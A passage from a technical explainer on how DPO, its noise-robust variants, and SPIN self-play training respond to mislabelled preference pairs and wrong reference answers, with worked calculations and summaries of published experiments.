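Developers can fit a separate reward model to the labels and then train the language model to earn high rewards. DPO skips the reward model and treats $\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$ as the reward of an answer. The difference between the two answers' rewards is $\beta m$, where $m$ is the margin, so $\sigma(\beta m)$ is in effect the probability that the language model assigns to the stored ranking. The DPO loss, $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, is therefore the SFT loss applied to a ranking instead of a text.

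### How hard a mislabelled pair pushes

For a single pair, DPO changes the model's parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\nabla_\theta m$$

The last factor, $\nabla_\theta m$, is the direction that raises the margin fastest. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the pair's weight. It equals $1 - \sigma(\beta m)$, the probability the model assigns to the opposite ranking.

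At the start of DPO training, every pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. A pair that ranks 9 above 6 therefore starts with the same weight as one that ranks 6 above 9, even though the imagined model in the balloon example gives 90% of its probability to 6. If 100 of 1,000 pairs are in the wrong order, they supply 10% of the initial push, compared with about half in the SFT example.

This advantage disappears as the model learns. Suppose the 1,000 pairs are so similar that the model treats them all alike, and it comes to give the right ranking a probability of 90%. Each correct pair now has a weight of 0.1 and each mislabelled pair a weight of 0.9. The 900 correct pairs have a total weight of 90, and so do the 100 mislabelled ones. The two groups push the model in opposite directions, so it stops improving. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *ROPO* that DPO's weighting can amplify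 errors in this way.

A mislabelled pair can also keep pushing the model towards the wrong answer long after the model has learned it. If training raised the probability of the wrong answer, 9, from 5% to 95% and lowered that of the right answer, 6, from 90% to 3%, the margin would be about 6.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pair's weight would still be 0.35, whereas the push in SFT would have dropped to 0.05.

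When a model sees the same pairs repeatedly, it can memorise the mislabelled ones individually. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts after swapping the chosen and rejected summaries in 20% of the preference pairs. GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the stored ones 56.8% of the time after one pass through the data, but 48.6% after three.

### Why random flips weaken a preference without reversing it

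Liang and colleagues also calculate what DPO learns if it minimises its loss on unlimited data. Let $P$ be the true probability that people prefer the first answer, and suppose that each label flips with probability $\epsilon$, whatever the answers contain. The trained model's preference probability is then

$$P_{\text{learned}} = P + (1 - 2P)\,\epsilon$$

For $P = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, this gives $0.9 - 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. Counting labels gives the same number. People prefer the first answer 90% of the time, and 80% of those labels are not flipped, so they make up 72% of all labels. Another 2% are labels for the second answer that were flipped to favour the first. DPO learns the share of labels that favour each answer, just as SFT learns the share of references that give each answer.

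The formula also shows why the ranking survives. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$P_{\text{learned}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2\epsilon)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random label flips move the preference towards 50%, but they can't reverse it while the flip rate $\epsilon$ is below 50%. With 40% of labels flipped, a 90% preference for the right answer falls to 58%.

A weaker preference changes what the model writes. The reward difference falls from 2.2 to about 1.05 when $\epsilon$ is 0.2. With $\beta = 0.5$, training on clean labels would multiply the odds of the better answer against the worse one by 81, while training on the flipped labels would multiply them by about 8.

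### When the ranking does reverse

The calculation applies separately to each kind of pair that the model can recognise, so the result depends on the error rate within each kind. Suppose that in 5% of a dataset's pairs the better answer is short and correct and the worse one is long and wrong. Annotators favour length and reverse 60% of these pairs, but make no mistakes elsewhere. The dataset's overall error rate is only 3%, but in these pairs a preference of 0.9 for the better answer becomes $0.9 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.42$, and the model learns to rank the wrong answer first.

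More data of the same kind would only strengthen the reversed ranking. A language model can easily recognise a short answer, so it can learn the reversed ranking for these pairs even though most labels in the full dataset are correct. If it could not tell these pairs from the rest, the correct majority would outweigh their labels. Local error rates can also reach 100% when a rule produces the rankings. SPIN, for example, always ranks the stored answer first, even if that answer is wrong.

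### How fast performance falls

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of wrong labels at known rates. To know the rates exactly, they treated a large reward model's rankings as correct. A much smaller model with 770 million parameters wrote pairs of answers for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and holding a helpful conversation. The reward model ranked each pair, and they corrupted between 5% and 50% of the rankings before DPO training. They then counted how often the reward model preferred the smaller model's answers after DPO to its answers before.

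When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, 10 more percentage points of errors lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, and made it slightly worse at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Liang and colleagues cite the study as showing that a 10% increase in errors causes a 30% loss, but losses that steep appeared only at very high error rates.

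A result from Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, helps to explain the steep drop. In a simplified setting, they find that a corrected form of DPO needs roughly

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\epsilon)^2}$$

times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels to reach the same quality. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. With a dataset of fixed size, performance should therefore hold up for a while and then collapse.

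Gao and colleagues compared independent flips with two kinds of error that are more common when the answers are close in quality. At the same error rate, all three did about equal harm. None of the three consistently favours a recognisable kind of wrong answer, so the comparison doesn't cover systematic errors. Using a larger $\beta$ to keep the model closer to its starting point did not reduce the damage, and in some cases increased it.

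### When a model still ranks new pairs correctly

Im and Li ask how often a trained model ranks a new pair in the wrong order, regardless of how strong its preference is. In their theory, prompts belong to two groups with opposite correct rankings, and the model represents each prompt as a point on a sphere. If the points of each group lie close together and the groups lie far apart, the model makes almost no mistakes on new pairs as long as

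$$\epsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training pairs, $\gamma$ measures how tightly each group clusters, and $C$ is a constant. With more pairs, the limit moves closer to 50%. Going from 200 pairs to 20,000 shrinks the square root from about 0.16 to 0.02. Loosening the clusters from $\gamma = 2$ to $\gamma = 1/8$ makes the distance from 50% 8.5 times as large. Because the constant is unspecified, the formula predicts trends and not the error rate that a particular dataset can tolerate.

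The analysis also assumes that training stops after a limited number of steps, before the model has fitted the data closely. Stopping early is common practice and gives the model less opportunity to memorise flipped pairs.

To test the trends, Im and Li trained Llama 3.1 8B on statements with or without a certain trait, flipping 0% to 50% of the labels. One trait was a willingness to make "acausal trades", deals between parties that can't influence each other. The model's representations of the two groups of statements were 18.3 units apart for this trait, but only 5.1 apart for the other, a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy held up to a higher error rate on the first trait than on the second, where it soon began to fall in an almost straight line towards 50%. IPO and SLiC, the two relatives of DPO, gave similar results.

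The distance depends on the model as well as the data. On the safety trait, it was 3.3 for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, which was the least robust to flipped labels, and 7.2 for a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained to follow instructions, which was the most robust. Im and Li suggest measuring the distance before training and choosing a noise-robust method if it is small.

This task is close to sorting statements into two piles, so hundreds of examples teach the same distinction and random errors cancel out. Pairs of chatbot replies are much more varied, and fewer of them teach any one distinction. Im and Li also expect the theorem to hold with the average error rate when rates differ between items. That seems reasonable only if the rates don't depend on the content. If 60% of the labels were wrong in one of two equal-sized groups and none were wrong in the other, the average would be 30%,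 but most labels in the first group would still be wrong.

### Label smoothing and the debiased loss

A simple repair is to trust each label a little less. *Conservative DPO* (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies an older technique called label smoothing. Write $L_+$ for the DPO loss on the stored ranking and $L_-$ for the loss on the opposite one. The new loss is

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\epsilon)\,L_+ + \epsilon\,L_-$$

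If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the loss treats each label as 90% likely to be right. A pair's weight becomes $\sigma(-\beta m) - \epsilon$, which reaches zero when the model gives the stored ranking a probability of 90%. Beyond that point, training on the pair reduces the margin $m$. This limits how firmly a model can memorise a single wrong label, whereas the plain DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

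But smoothing doesn't undo the flips already in the data. Averaged over many pairs, it has the same effect as flipping another fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels. In the earlier example, 20% flips reduced a preference of 0.9 to 0.74. Smoothing with $\epsilon = 0.2$ reduces it further, to $0.74 - 0.48 \times 0.2 \approx 0.64$.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose subtracting the opposite loss instead of adding it. Their *robust DPO* (rDPO) uses

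$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L_+ - \epsilon\,L_-}{1-2\epsilon}$$

This is the correction from the mushroom example, with the same error rate for both labels. Suppose 20% of the labels are flipped and the model gives the right ranking a probability of 90%. Its DPO loss is 0.105 on the right ranking and 2.303 on the wrong one. If the label is right, the rDPO loss is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.105 - 0.2 \times 2.303}{0.6} \approx -0.627$$

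and if the label is flipped, it is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 2.303 - 0.2 \times 0.105}{0.6} \approx 3.035$$

The average is $0.8 \times (-0.627) + 0.2 \times 3.035 \approx 0.105$, which is the loss DPO would have with clean labels. Without the correction, the average would be 0.545.

The correction works only on average. The next table gives the weights in the same example. In the last column, a positive number means that the pairs together push the model towards the right ranking:

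| Method | Correct pair | Flipped pair | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.10 | none | 0.10 |
| DPO, 20% flipped | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| cDPO, 20% flipped | −0.10 | 0.70 | −0.22 |
| rDPO, 20% flipped | 0.43 | 1.23 | 0.10 |

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a flipped pair pushes the model harder in the wrong direction under rDPO than under plain DPO. The method relies on four correct pairs to outweigh each flipped one. If all the errors concern one kind of question, no correct pairs offset them there, and rDPO strengthens the mistake.

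The method also assumes that developers know the error rate. If they set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 when 20% of the labels are flipped, a true preference of 0.9 is estimated as 0.80, which is closer than the uncorrected 0.74. Overestimating the error rate is riskier. If 10% of the labels are flipped and developers assume 20%, the preference that minimises the loss would be 1.03. Since no probability can exceed 1, the loss has no minimum, and training keeps raising the margin for as long as it runs.

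Ray Chowdhury and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ for HH-RLHF by trying values from 0.1 to 0.4 and keeping 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels from the same dataset. Since the held-out labels contain the same kinds of error, that choice doesn't show how many labels are wrong.

### How well the two corrections work

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on a task where the model completes film reviews and should make them positive. A sentiment classifier supplied the correct rankings for 10,000 training pairs, and they flipped 40%. After 1,000 training steps, the classifier gave the completions these average scores, on a scale where clean training reaches 0.99:

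| Method | Score with 40% flips |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |

The test suits rDPO unusually well because the error rate is known, every pair is judged on the same simple quality, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues removed pairs whose scores were too close. Smoothing did help when they instead trained separate reward models on the flipped labels. The final score rose from 0.78 without a correction to 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the debiased loss.

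Other groups found smaller gains. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, flipped the preference labels on a share of the pairs, and had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. With 40% flips, DPO won 82.7% of the comparisons, rDPO 83.2% and cDPO only 58.9%. With no added flips, DPO won 90.6% and rDPO 87.0%. rDPO helped more on Reddit summaries, where it raised Llama 2 7B's win rate at 40% flips from 35.2% to 46.0%.

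In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw almost no benefit from rDPO, even when they gave it the true rate of added flips. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. With 40% of pairs flipped, GPT-4o-mini preferred the DPO model's answers to reference answers 79.6% of the time, and the rDPO model's 79.7% of the time. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 55.5% and 55.2%. Both datasets already contain an unknown number of errors, so the rate of added flips is not quite the rate that rDPO needs.

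### Symmetric losses

Nishimori and colleagues propose a repair that doesn't need the error rate. Write $z = \beta m$ for the reward difference. A loss $\ell$ is *symmetric* if the losses on the two possible rankings always add up to the same constant:

$$\ell(z) + \ell(-z) = K$$

With a share $\epsilon$ of flipped labels, the average loss is

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z) + \epsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\epsilon)\,\ell(z) + \epsilon K$$

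As long as $\epsilon$ is below one half, the flips only shrink the loss by a fixed factor and add a constant, so the ideal model is the same with and without flips. The DPO loss lacks this property because the sum of $L_+$ and $L_-$ changes with the model's prediction. The sum is 1.39 when the model is undecided and 2.41 when it gives one ranking a probability of 90%.

One symmetric choice is the sigmoid loss, $1 - \sigma(z)$, which is the probability the model gives to the opposite of the stored ranking. It is the $-p$ loss from SFT applied to rankings, so the push is again $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the probability of the stored ranking. Once the model gives the right ranking 90%, a correct pair and a flipped pair push in opposite directions with the same strength, 0.09, so the net push favors the ranking that more pairs support.

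With the sigmoid loss, however, the model no longer learns how strong a preference is. Liang and colleagues prove that this loss pushes the model toward certainty about every preference, so a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split lead to the same result. Their method, ROPO, adds a small share of the DPO loss, partly to keep the model from ignoring minority views. The sigmoid loss also has the main drawback of the $-p$ loss, which is that the model learns slowly from correct labels that contradict it.

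Nishimori and colleagues first tested symmetric losses on pairs of handwritten digits, in which the larger digit should usually win. With 40% of the labels flipped, a network trained with the sigmoid loss, which is symmetric, ranked 68.8% of new pairs correctly, compared with 58.3% for the logistic loss, which DPO uses. The gains at 40% flips were smaller in the Llama experiments, where the sigmoid loss reached 82.1% on HH-RLHF, 2.5 points above DPO, and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, 5.2 points above. With no added flips, it was still 3 points ahead on UltraFeedback, either because the original labels contain errors or because the loss suits that dataset for other reasons.

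Liang and colleagues saw a similar benefit on UltraFeedback. With 40% of the preference labels flipped, changing the loss alone raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. The full ROPO method, which also discards suspicious pairs and generates new pairs, reached 87.7%.

The proof for symmetric losses allows the error rate to differ depending on whether the better answer comes first or second in a pair. Nishimori and colleagues motivate this with an annotator who always favours GPT-4's answers over those of an older model. This annotator is wrong whenever GPT-4's answer is worse, so if GPT-4's style is recognisable, the errors depend on the answers' content, a case the proof excludes. Nishimori and colleagues describe errors that vary between items as an open problem.

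### Flips that follow a pattern

Randomly flipped labels are an easy test because they satisfy the assumptions behind all these corrections. The flips affect every kind of pair at the same rate, the researcher knows that rate, and most labels remain correct for every kind of pair. A method can therefore pass the test by following the majority. When the errors follow a pattern, the majority may be wrong on the pairs that need correcting.

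Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random flips with flips that depend on length. They trained the small model Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF. In one version, they flipped pairs at random. In the other, they chose pairs to flip by the length of the replies, so that the labels came to favour shorter ones. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked in the same order as the stored label:

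| Share flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, random | Dr.DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 |

Flipping 10% of the pairs by length lowered plain DPO's accuracy by 11.6 points, almost twice as much as flipping 40% at random. Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy preferences, beat plain DPO at every rate of random flips. It also did much better with 10% length-based flips, but it fell below plain DPO from 20% on and did worse than guessing at 40%. Plain DPO's accuracy rose when length-based flips increased from 10% to 20%, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance, but Dr.DPO's losses are larger.

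Dr.DPO uses *distributionally robust optimization*. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) explains that methods of this type train for the worst case among many datasets that resemble the one collected. They don't require a known error rate, but developers have to decide how far these datasets can differ from the collected one. The range of datasets is still centred on the collected data, so if the collected labels favour short replies, most datasets close to them will too. This may be why Dr.DPO offers little protection against a shared bias.

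Kim and colleagues criticise such methods for also guarding against unlikely prompts and answers, which can make training too cautious. Their alternative, DPO-PRO, allows only the preference probability to vary. If a share $q$ of annotators prefers the first answer and the model favours that answer too, the method trains on

$$\hat p = q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

or on 0 if the result is negative, where $\rho$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose 7 of 10 annotators prefer the first answer and $\rho$ is 0.1. The method lowers the 70% to about 55%, so the model learns only a slight preference. If all ten agree, the square root is 0 and the method trusts them completely. Ten doctors who followed the same outdated guideline would get full trust. So would a single annotator, because one label gives a $q$ of 0 or 1, unless developers smooth the labels first.

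Cho and colleagues' method, GAPO, makes small changes to the model's parameters and gives less weight to the pairs whose margins shrink most. It handled length-based flips better than DPO and Dr.DPO at flip rates from 10% to 30%, but at 40% it scored 52.0%, the same as plain DPO. GAPO therefore stops helping when most of the relevant labels share a bias.

The same problem appears outside language models. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots from preferences whose errors depended on features of the robots' behaviour. In most settings, a method with no protection against wrong labels outperformed a leading method designed to handle them. They also found that when language models supply the preferences, their errors resemble these feature-dependent ones. Developers who use a language model to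 rank answers should therefore not expect robust methods to help as much as they do when labels are flipped at random.

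## Self-play training that always ranks the reference first

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs preference pairs but nobody to rank them, because it always puts the stored answer first, right or wrong.

### One round of SPIN

Chen and colleagues start from a model that has already been through SFT, and they reuse the prompts and stored answers from that stage. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model writes an answer to every prompt.
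2. A script pairs each of these answers with the stored one, marking the stored answer as chosen and the model's answer as rejected.
3. The model trains on the pairs, and the result becomes the current model for the next round.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a game between two versions of one model. The older version generates answers meant to pass for those in the dataset, and the newer version learns to tell the two apart. No person or program judges which answer is better, so the newer version learns only which answer came from the dataset.

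For a stored answer $y$ and a model's answer $y'$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\lambda m}\right), \qquad m = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_t(y' \mid x)}$$

where $p_t$ is the model at the start of the round. This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, except that the frozen copy of the model changes every round.

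From the second round on, Chen and colleagues also keep the previous round's pairs in the training data. In the balloon question, the correct answer, 6, can therefore remain as a rejected answer for another round, even if the model no longer generates it.

### What SPIN gained

Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, that had been through SFT on 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat collection. They used 50,000 of the prompts and ran four rounds. The model's average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, six tests in subjects such as mathematics and common sense, rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two together about 1. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78.

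Two more passes of SFT on the same dialogues added at most 1%, much less than SPIN did. Chen and colleagues also compared SPIN with a model trained from the same starting point with DPO on about 62,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4. SPIN did about as well after one round and better after two, without any new rankings.

These gains suggest that the stored answers were, on the whole, better than the model's own. Chen and colleagues call the stored answers human, but they also report that the UltraChat dialogues came from OpenAI's Turbo APIs, which give programs access to OpenAI's chatbot models. SPIN was therefore training a small model to write like OpenAI's models, which makes it less surprising that the stored answers were better.

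### The ceiling

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers puts a ceiling on the model's performance. A simple calculation shows roughly where it lies. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the stored answers is wrong, and the model answers correctly with probability $a$, whether or not the stored answer is right. SPIN ranks a right answer above a wrong one in a share $(1-\epsilon)(1-a)$ of the pairs, and a wrong answer above a right one in a share $\epsilon a$. The second share is larger as soon as

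$$a > 1 - \epsilon$$

or, in words, as soon as the model is more accurate than the references. With 5% of the references wrong, the balance changes as the model improves:

| Model's accuracy | Right ranked above wrong | Wrong ranked above right | Backward share of these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | 3% | 7% |
| 95% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 50% |
| 99% | 0.95% | 4.95% | 84% |

The same dataset can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. The calculation considers only correctness, though, and a strong model might still learn a better style from the pairs. The ceiling is also not strict, since random errors can average out, but SPIN repeats systematic errors in every round.

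SPIN starts from a model that has already been trained on every reference during SFT, which makes this worse. If that model still answers 6 to the balloon question, it has kept its correct arithmetic despite training on the reference's answer of 9. SPIN then trains it toward 9 again, this time with the correct answer as the rejected example.

### The Southampton example

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about the most popular form of transport for commuters in Southampton, England. The stored answer begins with a disclaimer about lacking current data, then gives buses as historically the most popular. Before SPIN, the model wrote that 55% of commuters use cars, 23% public transport and 12% bikes, while 10% walk. SPIN ranked the stored answer above this one. After one round, the model also began with a disclaimer, named public transport as the most popular choice,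 and mentioned private cars last.

Chen and colleagues present this as an improvement. They call the percentages incorrect and possibly invented, and point out that the new answer is closer to the stored one. But they cite no travel data, and official figures show more people travelling by car than by bus. Southampton City Council's (2021) plan for improving bus services reports that in the 2011 census, 54% of people drove to work and 9% took the bus. In the council's 2019 surveys of people entering the city centre in the morning, 56% came by car and 18% by bus. On one main road, Shirley Road, buses did carry 59% of travellers, so the stored answer would be right for that route.

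The 2011 census is old, but the 2021 census is a poor guide to normal commuting. The Office for National Statistics notes in *Travel to work, England and Wales* that lockdown restrictions were in force at the time. The word "historically" might also make the stored answer true of some earlier period, but the answer is wrong for the prompt's question, which is in the present tense.

The rejected answer was right about cars, but that doesn't make its percentages trustworthy. Its 55% is very close to the census figure, perhaps by luck. Its 12% for bikes looks much too high, since cyclists made up only 2% of people entering the centre in 2019. A person comparing the two answers might reasonably prefer the stored one because it is clearer about its limits, or the rejected one because it names the right form of transport, despite its false precision.

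Training on this pair encourages the model to stop quoting doubtful percentages and to stop putting cars first. The model's next answer made both changes. One answer can't prove that this pair caused them, because the model trained on 50,000 pairs and might have written something else on another attempt. But it shows how easily a reference error can look like progress when answers are judged only by their similarity to the reference.

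### The same destination as SFT

Chen and colleagues assume that the model is flexible enough to reproduce the data. They prove that further SPIN training can't lower the loss if the model's distribution over answers already matches the data's, and that if the two differ, further training can lower it for some value of $\lambda$. SPIN therefore has the same ideal end point as SFT, a model that reproduces the data, including any errors in it.

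A further theorem gives the path. If each round reaches the lowest possible loss, the next model is

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $\propto$ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. An answer becomes more likely if the data contains it more often than the model writes it, and $\lambda$ controls how large the change is.

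Suppose a model answers the Southampton question with "car" 70% of the time, "bus" 20% and "train" 10%. In an imagined dataset with many answers to the question, the shares are 10%, 85% and 5%. With $\lambda = 2$, the exponent is one half, and the formula multiplies each of the model's probabilities by the square root of the ratio. For "car", this gives $0.70 \times \sqrt{0.10/0.70} \approx 0.265$. The results for "bus" and "train" are about 0.412 and 0.071. Dividing all three by their sum, 0.748, gives the first new row of this table:

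| | Car | Bus | Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SPIN | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| After round 1 | 35% | 55% | 9% |
| After round 2 | 20% | 73% | 7% |
| After round 3 | 14% | 80% | 6% |
| Data | 10% | 85% | 5% |

One round makes the wrong answer the most common one. Ideal SFT would reach the last row directly, and SPIN with $\lambda = 1$ would reach it in one round, so a large $\lambda$ only delays the error.

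With a smaller $\lambda$, the model overshoots. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the first round would raise "bus" to 99%, well above its share of the data, and the second would return the model to its starting probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The model gets closer to the data over successive rounds only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5. Actual training usually stops well before the lowest possible loss, which makes these swings smaller. Chen and colleagues recommend a larger $\lambda$ as the model gets closer to the data, to keep training stable.

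Most training sets store only one answer per question, so that answer has a probability of 100% in the data. The formula also gives it 100% after one round, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The model copies a wrong reference only partly if training stops early or if training on similar questions with correct references moves it away from the error.

### The same first step

SPIN and SFT also begin in the same direction. At the start of a round, every pair has a weight of one half, as in DPO. The update from one pair is then

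$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SPIN}} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y' \mid x)\Big)$$

The first term in the brackets is the SFT update. The second averages out to zero, because the model itself wrote $y'$ and its probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\sum_{y'} p_\theta(y' \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y' \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_{y'} p_\theta(y' \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

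On average, then, SPIN's first step is the SFT step multiplied by $\lambda/2$. We can check this on the balloon question by treating each answer as a single token:

| Model's own answer | How often | Push on 9 | Push on 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | +1 | −1 |
| 9 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Another number | 5% | +1 | 0 |
| Average | | +0.95 | −0.90 |

Apart from the factor $\lambda/2$, these averages are exactly the pushes from SFT.

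SPIN therefore lacks the initial advantage of DPO on human-ranked pairs, where a wrong pair starts with no more influence than a right one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions like this one have wrong references. On the 900 questions with right references, the model writes the stored answer 90% of the time, so only about 90 pairs have any training signal. On the 100 questions with wrong references, about 95 pairs do. About half of the training signal comes from errors, as it does in SFT. When answers are longer, the model's answer rarely matches the reference exactly, so pairs with right references would still teach the model something about wording.

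### Where the two methods part

SPIN diverges from SFT as the model changes during a round. SPIN collects the rejected answers once, at the start, so after a few steps they no longer represent what the current model would write. The second term in the update then stops averaging to zero, and training keeps lowering the probability of the old answers.

As in DPO, a pair's weight decreases slowly when $\lambda$ is small, so SPIN keeps suppressing the correct 6 long after the model has almost stopped giving it.

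A larger $\lambda$ would make the push fade sooner. Starting a new round also changes the pairs, since a model that now writes 9 produces pairs of identical answers. Training on those pairs does no further harm, but it can't make the model write 6 again.

### When both answers become less likely

Like the DPO loss, the SPIN loss can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the reference is 9 and the model's own answer is 6. If the probability of 9 drops from 5% to 4% and that of 6 drops from 90% to 30%, the margin rises from 0 to about 0.88, and the model now gives 66% of its probability to other numbers. If the reference is wrong and 6 is right, training would have made the right answer much less likely without making the reference more likely.

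In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Noam Razin and colleagues studied how DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answer, an effect they called *likelihood displacement*. In one of their examples, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". The effect can't occur in the simplified balloon calculation, because each answer has a separate score and every pair raises the score of 9. In a real model, the two answers share parameters, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer can also lower that of the chosen one. Razin and colleagues found that the effect was associated with chosen and rejected answers that the model represents similarly. SPIN may therefore be more prone to it in later rounds, when the model's answers more closely resemble the stored ones.

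Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a related result in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*. They tracked SPIN's implicit reward, which is $\lambda$ times the increase in an answer's log-probability since the start of the round. Stored answers had higher rewards than the model's own answers, but became less likely than those answers during the rounds.

This does not show that both kinds of answer became less likely. If the probability of 9 rises from 5% to 20% and that of 6 falls from 90% to 75%, 9 has the higher reward, but the model still writes 6 most of the time. Wang, Sun and colleagues treat this mismatch as a defect, which it is when the references are right, but when a reference is wrong it can keep the model writing its correct answer.

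### Two attempts to stabilise SPIN

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, report that SPIN's average score peaked at iteration 2 in their tests and then declined. They attribute the decline to the loss, which depends only on the gap between the stored answer and the model's own. When the two answers are identical, the gap stays at 0 however the parameters change, so the loss can no longer guide training.

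This explanation fits questions with one stored answer that the model has already learned to reproduce, but it is less convincing when the data contains several answers to the same question. In that case, many pairs will contain different answers even if the model matches the data perfectly, and moving away from the data's distribution raises the average loss. Overshooting from a small $\lambda$ could also cause instability.

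Their alternative, SPACE, scores each answer separately. The model acts as a classifier that labels every answer as stored or self-written. Write $r(u) = \log \frac{p_\theta(u \mid x)}{p_t(u \mid x)}$ for the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of the round. With equal numbers of both kinds of answer, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SPACE}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-r(y')\big)$$

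The first term penalises any fall in the probability of the stored answer, 9. If that probability drops from 5% to 4%, the term rises from 0.69 to 0.81. SPIN's loss has no separate term for the stored answer. Likelihood displacement is still possible with the penalty, because a large enough fall in the other answer's probability can lower the total loss.

SPACE using 50,000 stored answers significantly outperformed SFT on 200,000. The largest gains were on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, where scores rose from 37.68% to 46.02%, and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where they rose from 23.63% to 35.90%. Wang, Chen and colleagues also prove that SPACE converges stably to the distribution of the data. If the dataset contains errors, SPACE therefore converges stably to those too.

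Wang, Sun and colleagues tried a different remedy, T-SPIN, which adds a third answer, $y_0$, from the model as it was before the first round. The loss is

$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}} = \ell\left(\alpha \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}\right) + b\,\ell\left(\alpha \log \frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\ell$ can be the same logistic loss as in SPIN, and $\alpha$ and $b$ are constants. The first part ranks the stored answer above the current model's answer, and the second ranks the current answer above the original one. Even when the current answers have become indistinguishable from the stored ones, the second part still provides a signal.

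The second part assumes that later versions of the model give better answers than the first, which can be false when the reference is wrong. Once the model has learned to answer 9, T-SPIN ranks that answer above the original model's correct answer, 6. The correct answer then stays in the training data, ranked last of the three answers in every later round.

T-SPIN also drops the comparison with a frozen model, so that the answers it rewards are the ones the model is more likely to write. In experiments by Wang, Sun and colleagues, stored answers remained more likely than the model's own, as intended. But this change gives more weight to references the model is unlikely to write. At the start of training on the balloon question, with $\alpha = 1$, the first part of the loss gives a weight of 0.95 to a pair that ranks 9 above 6 and 0.05 to a pair that ranks 6 above 9, while SPIN would give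 both pairs 0.5.

With a quarter of the stored answers, T-SPIN matched or outperformed SFT on the full set. Needing fewer answers is useful if developers use the resources they save to check the ones they keep. Otherwise, each remaining error makes up a larger share of the dataset, and the model is trained on it again in every round.

### Which method copies more errors?

The comparisons between SFT and these self-play methods vary the training method and the number of examples, and measure scores on standard tests. They don't vary the share of wrong references, so they can't show which method leads a model to copy more errors from the same faulty dataset. A method could raise a model's score by improving its answers to most questions while still teaching it the wrong answer to a few.

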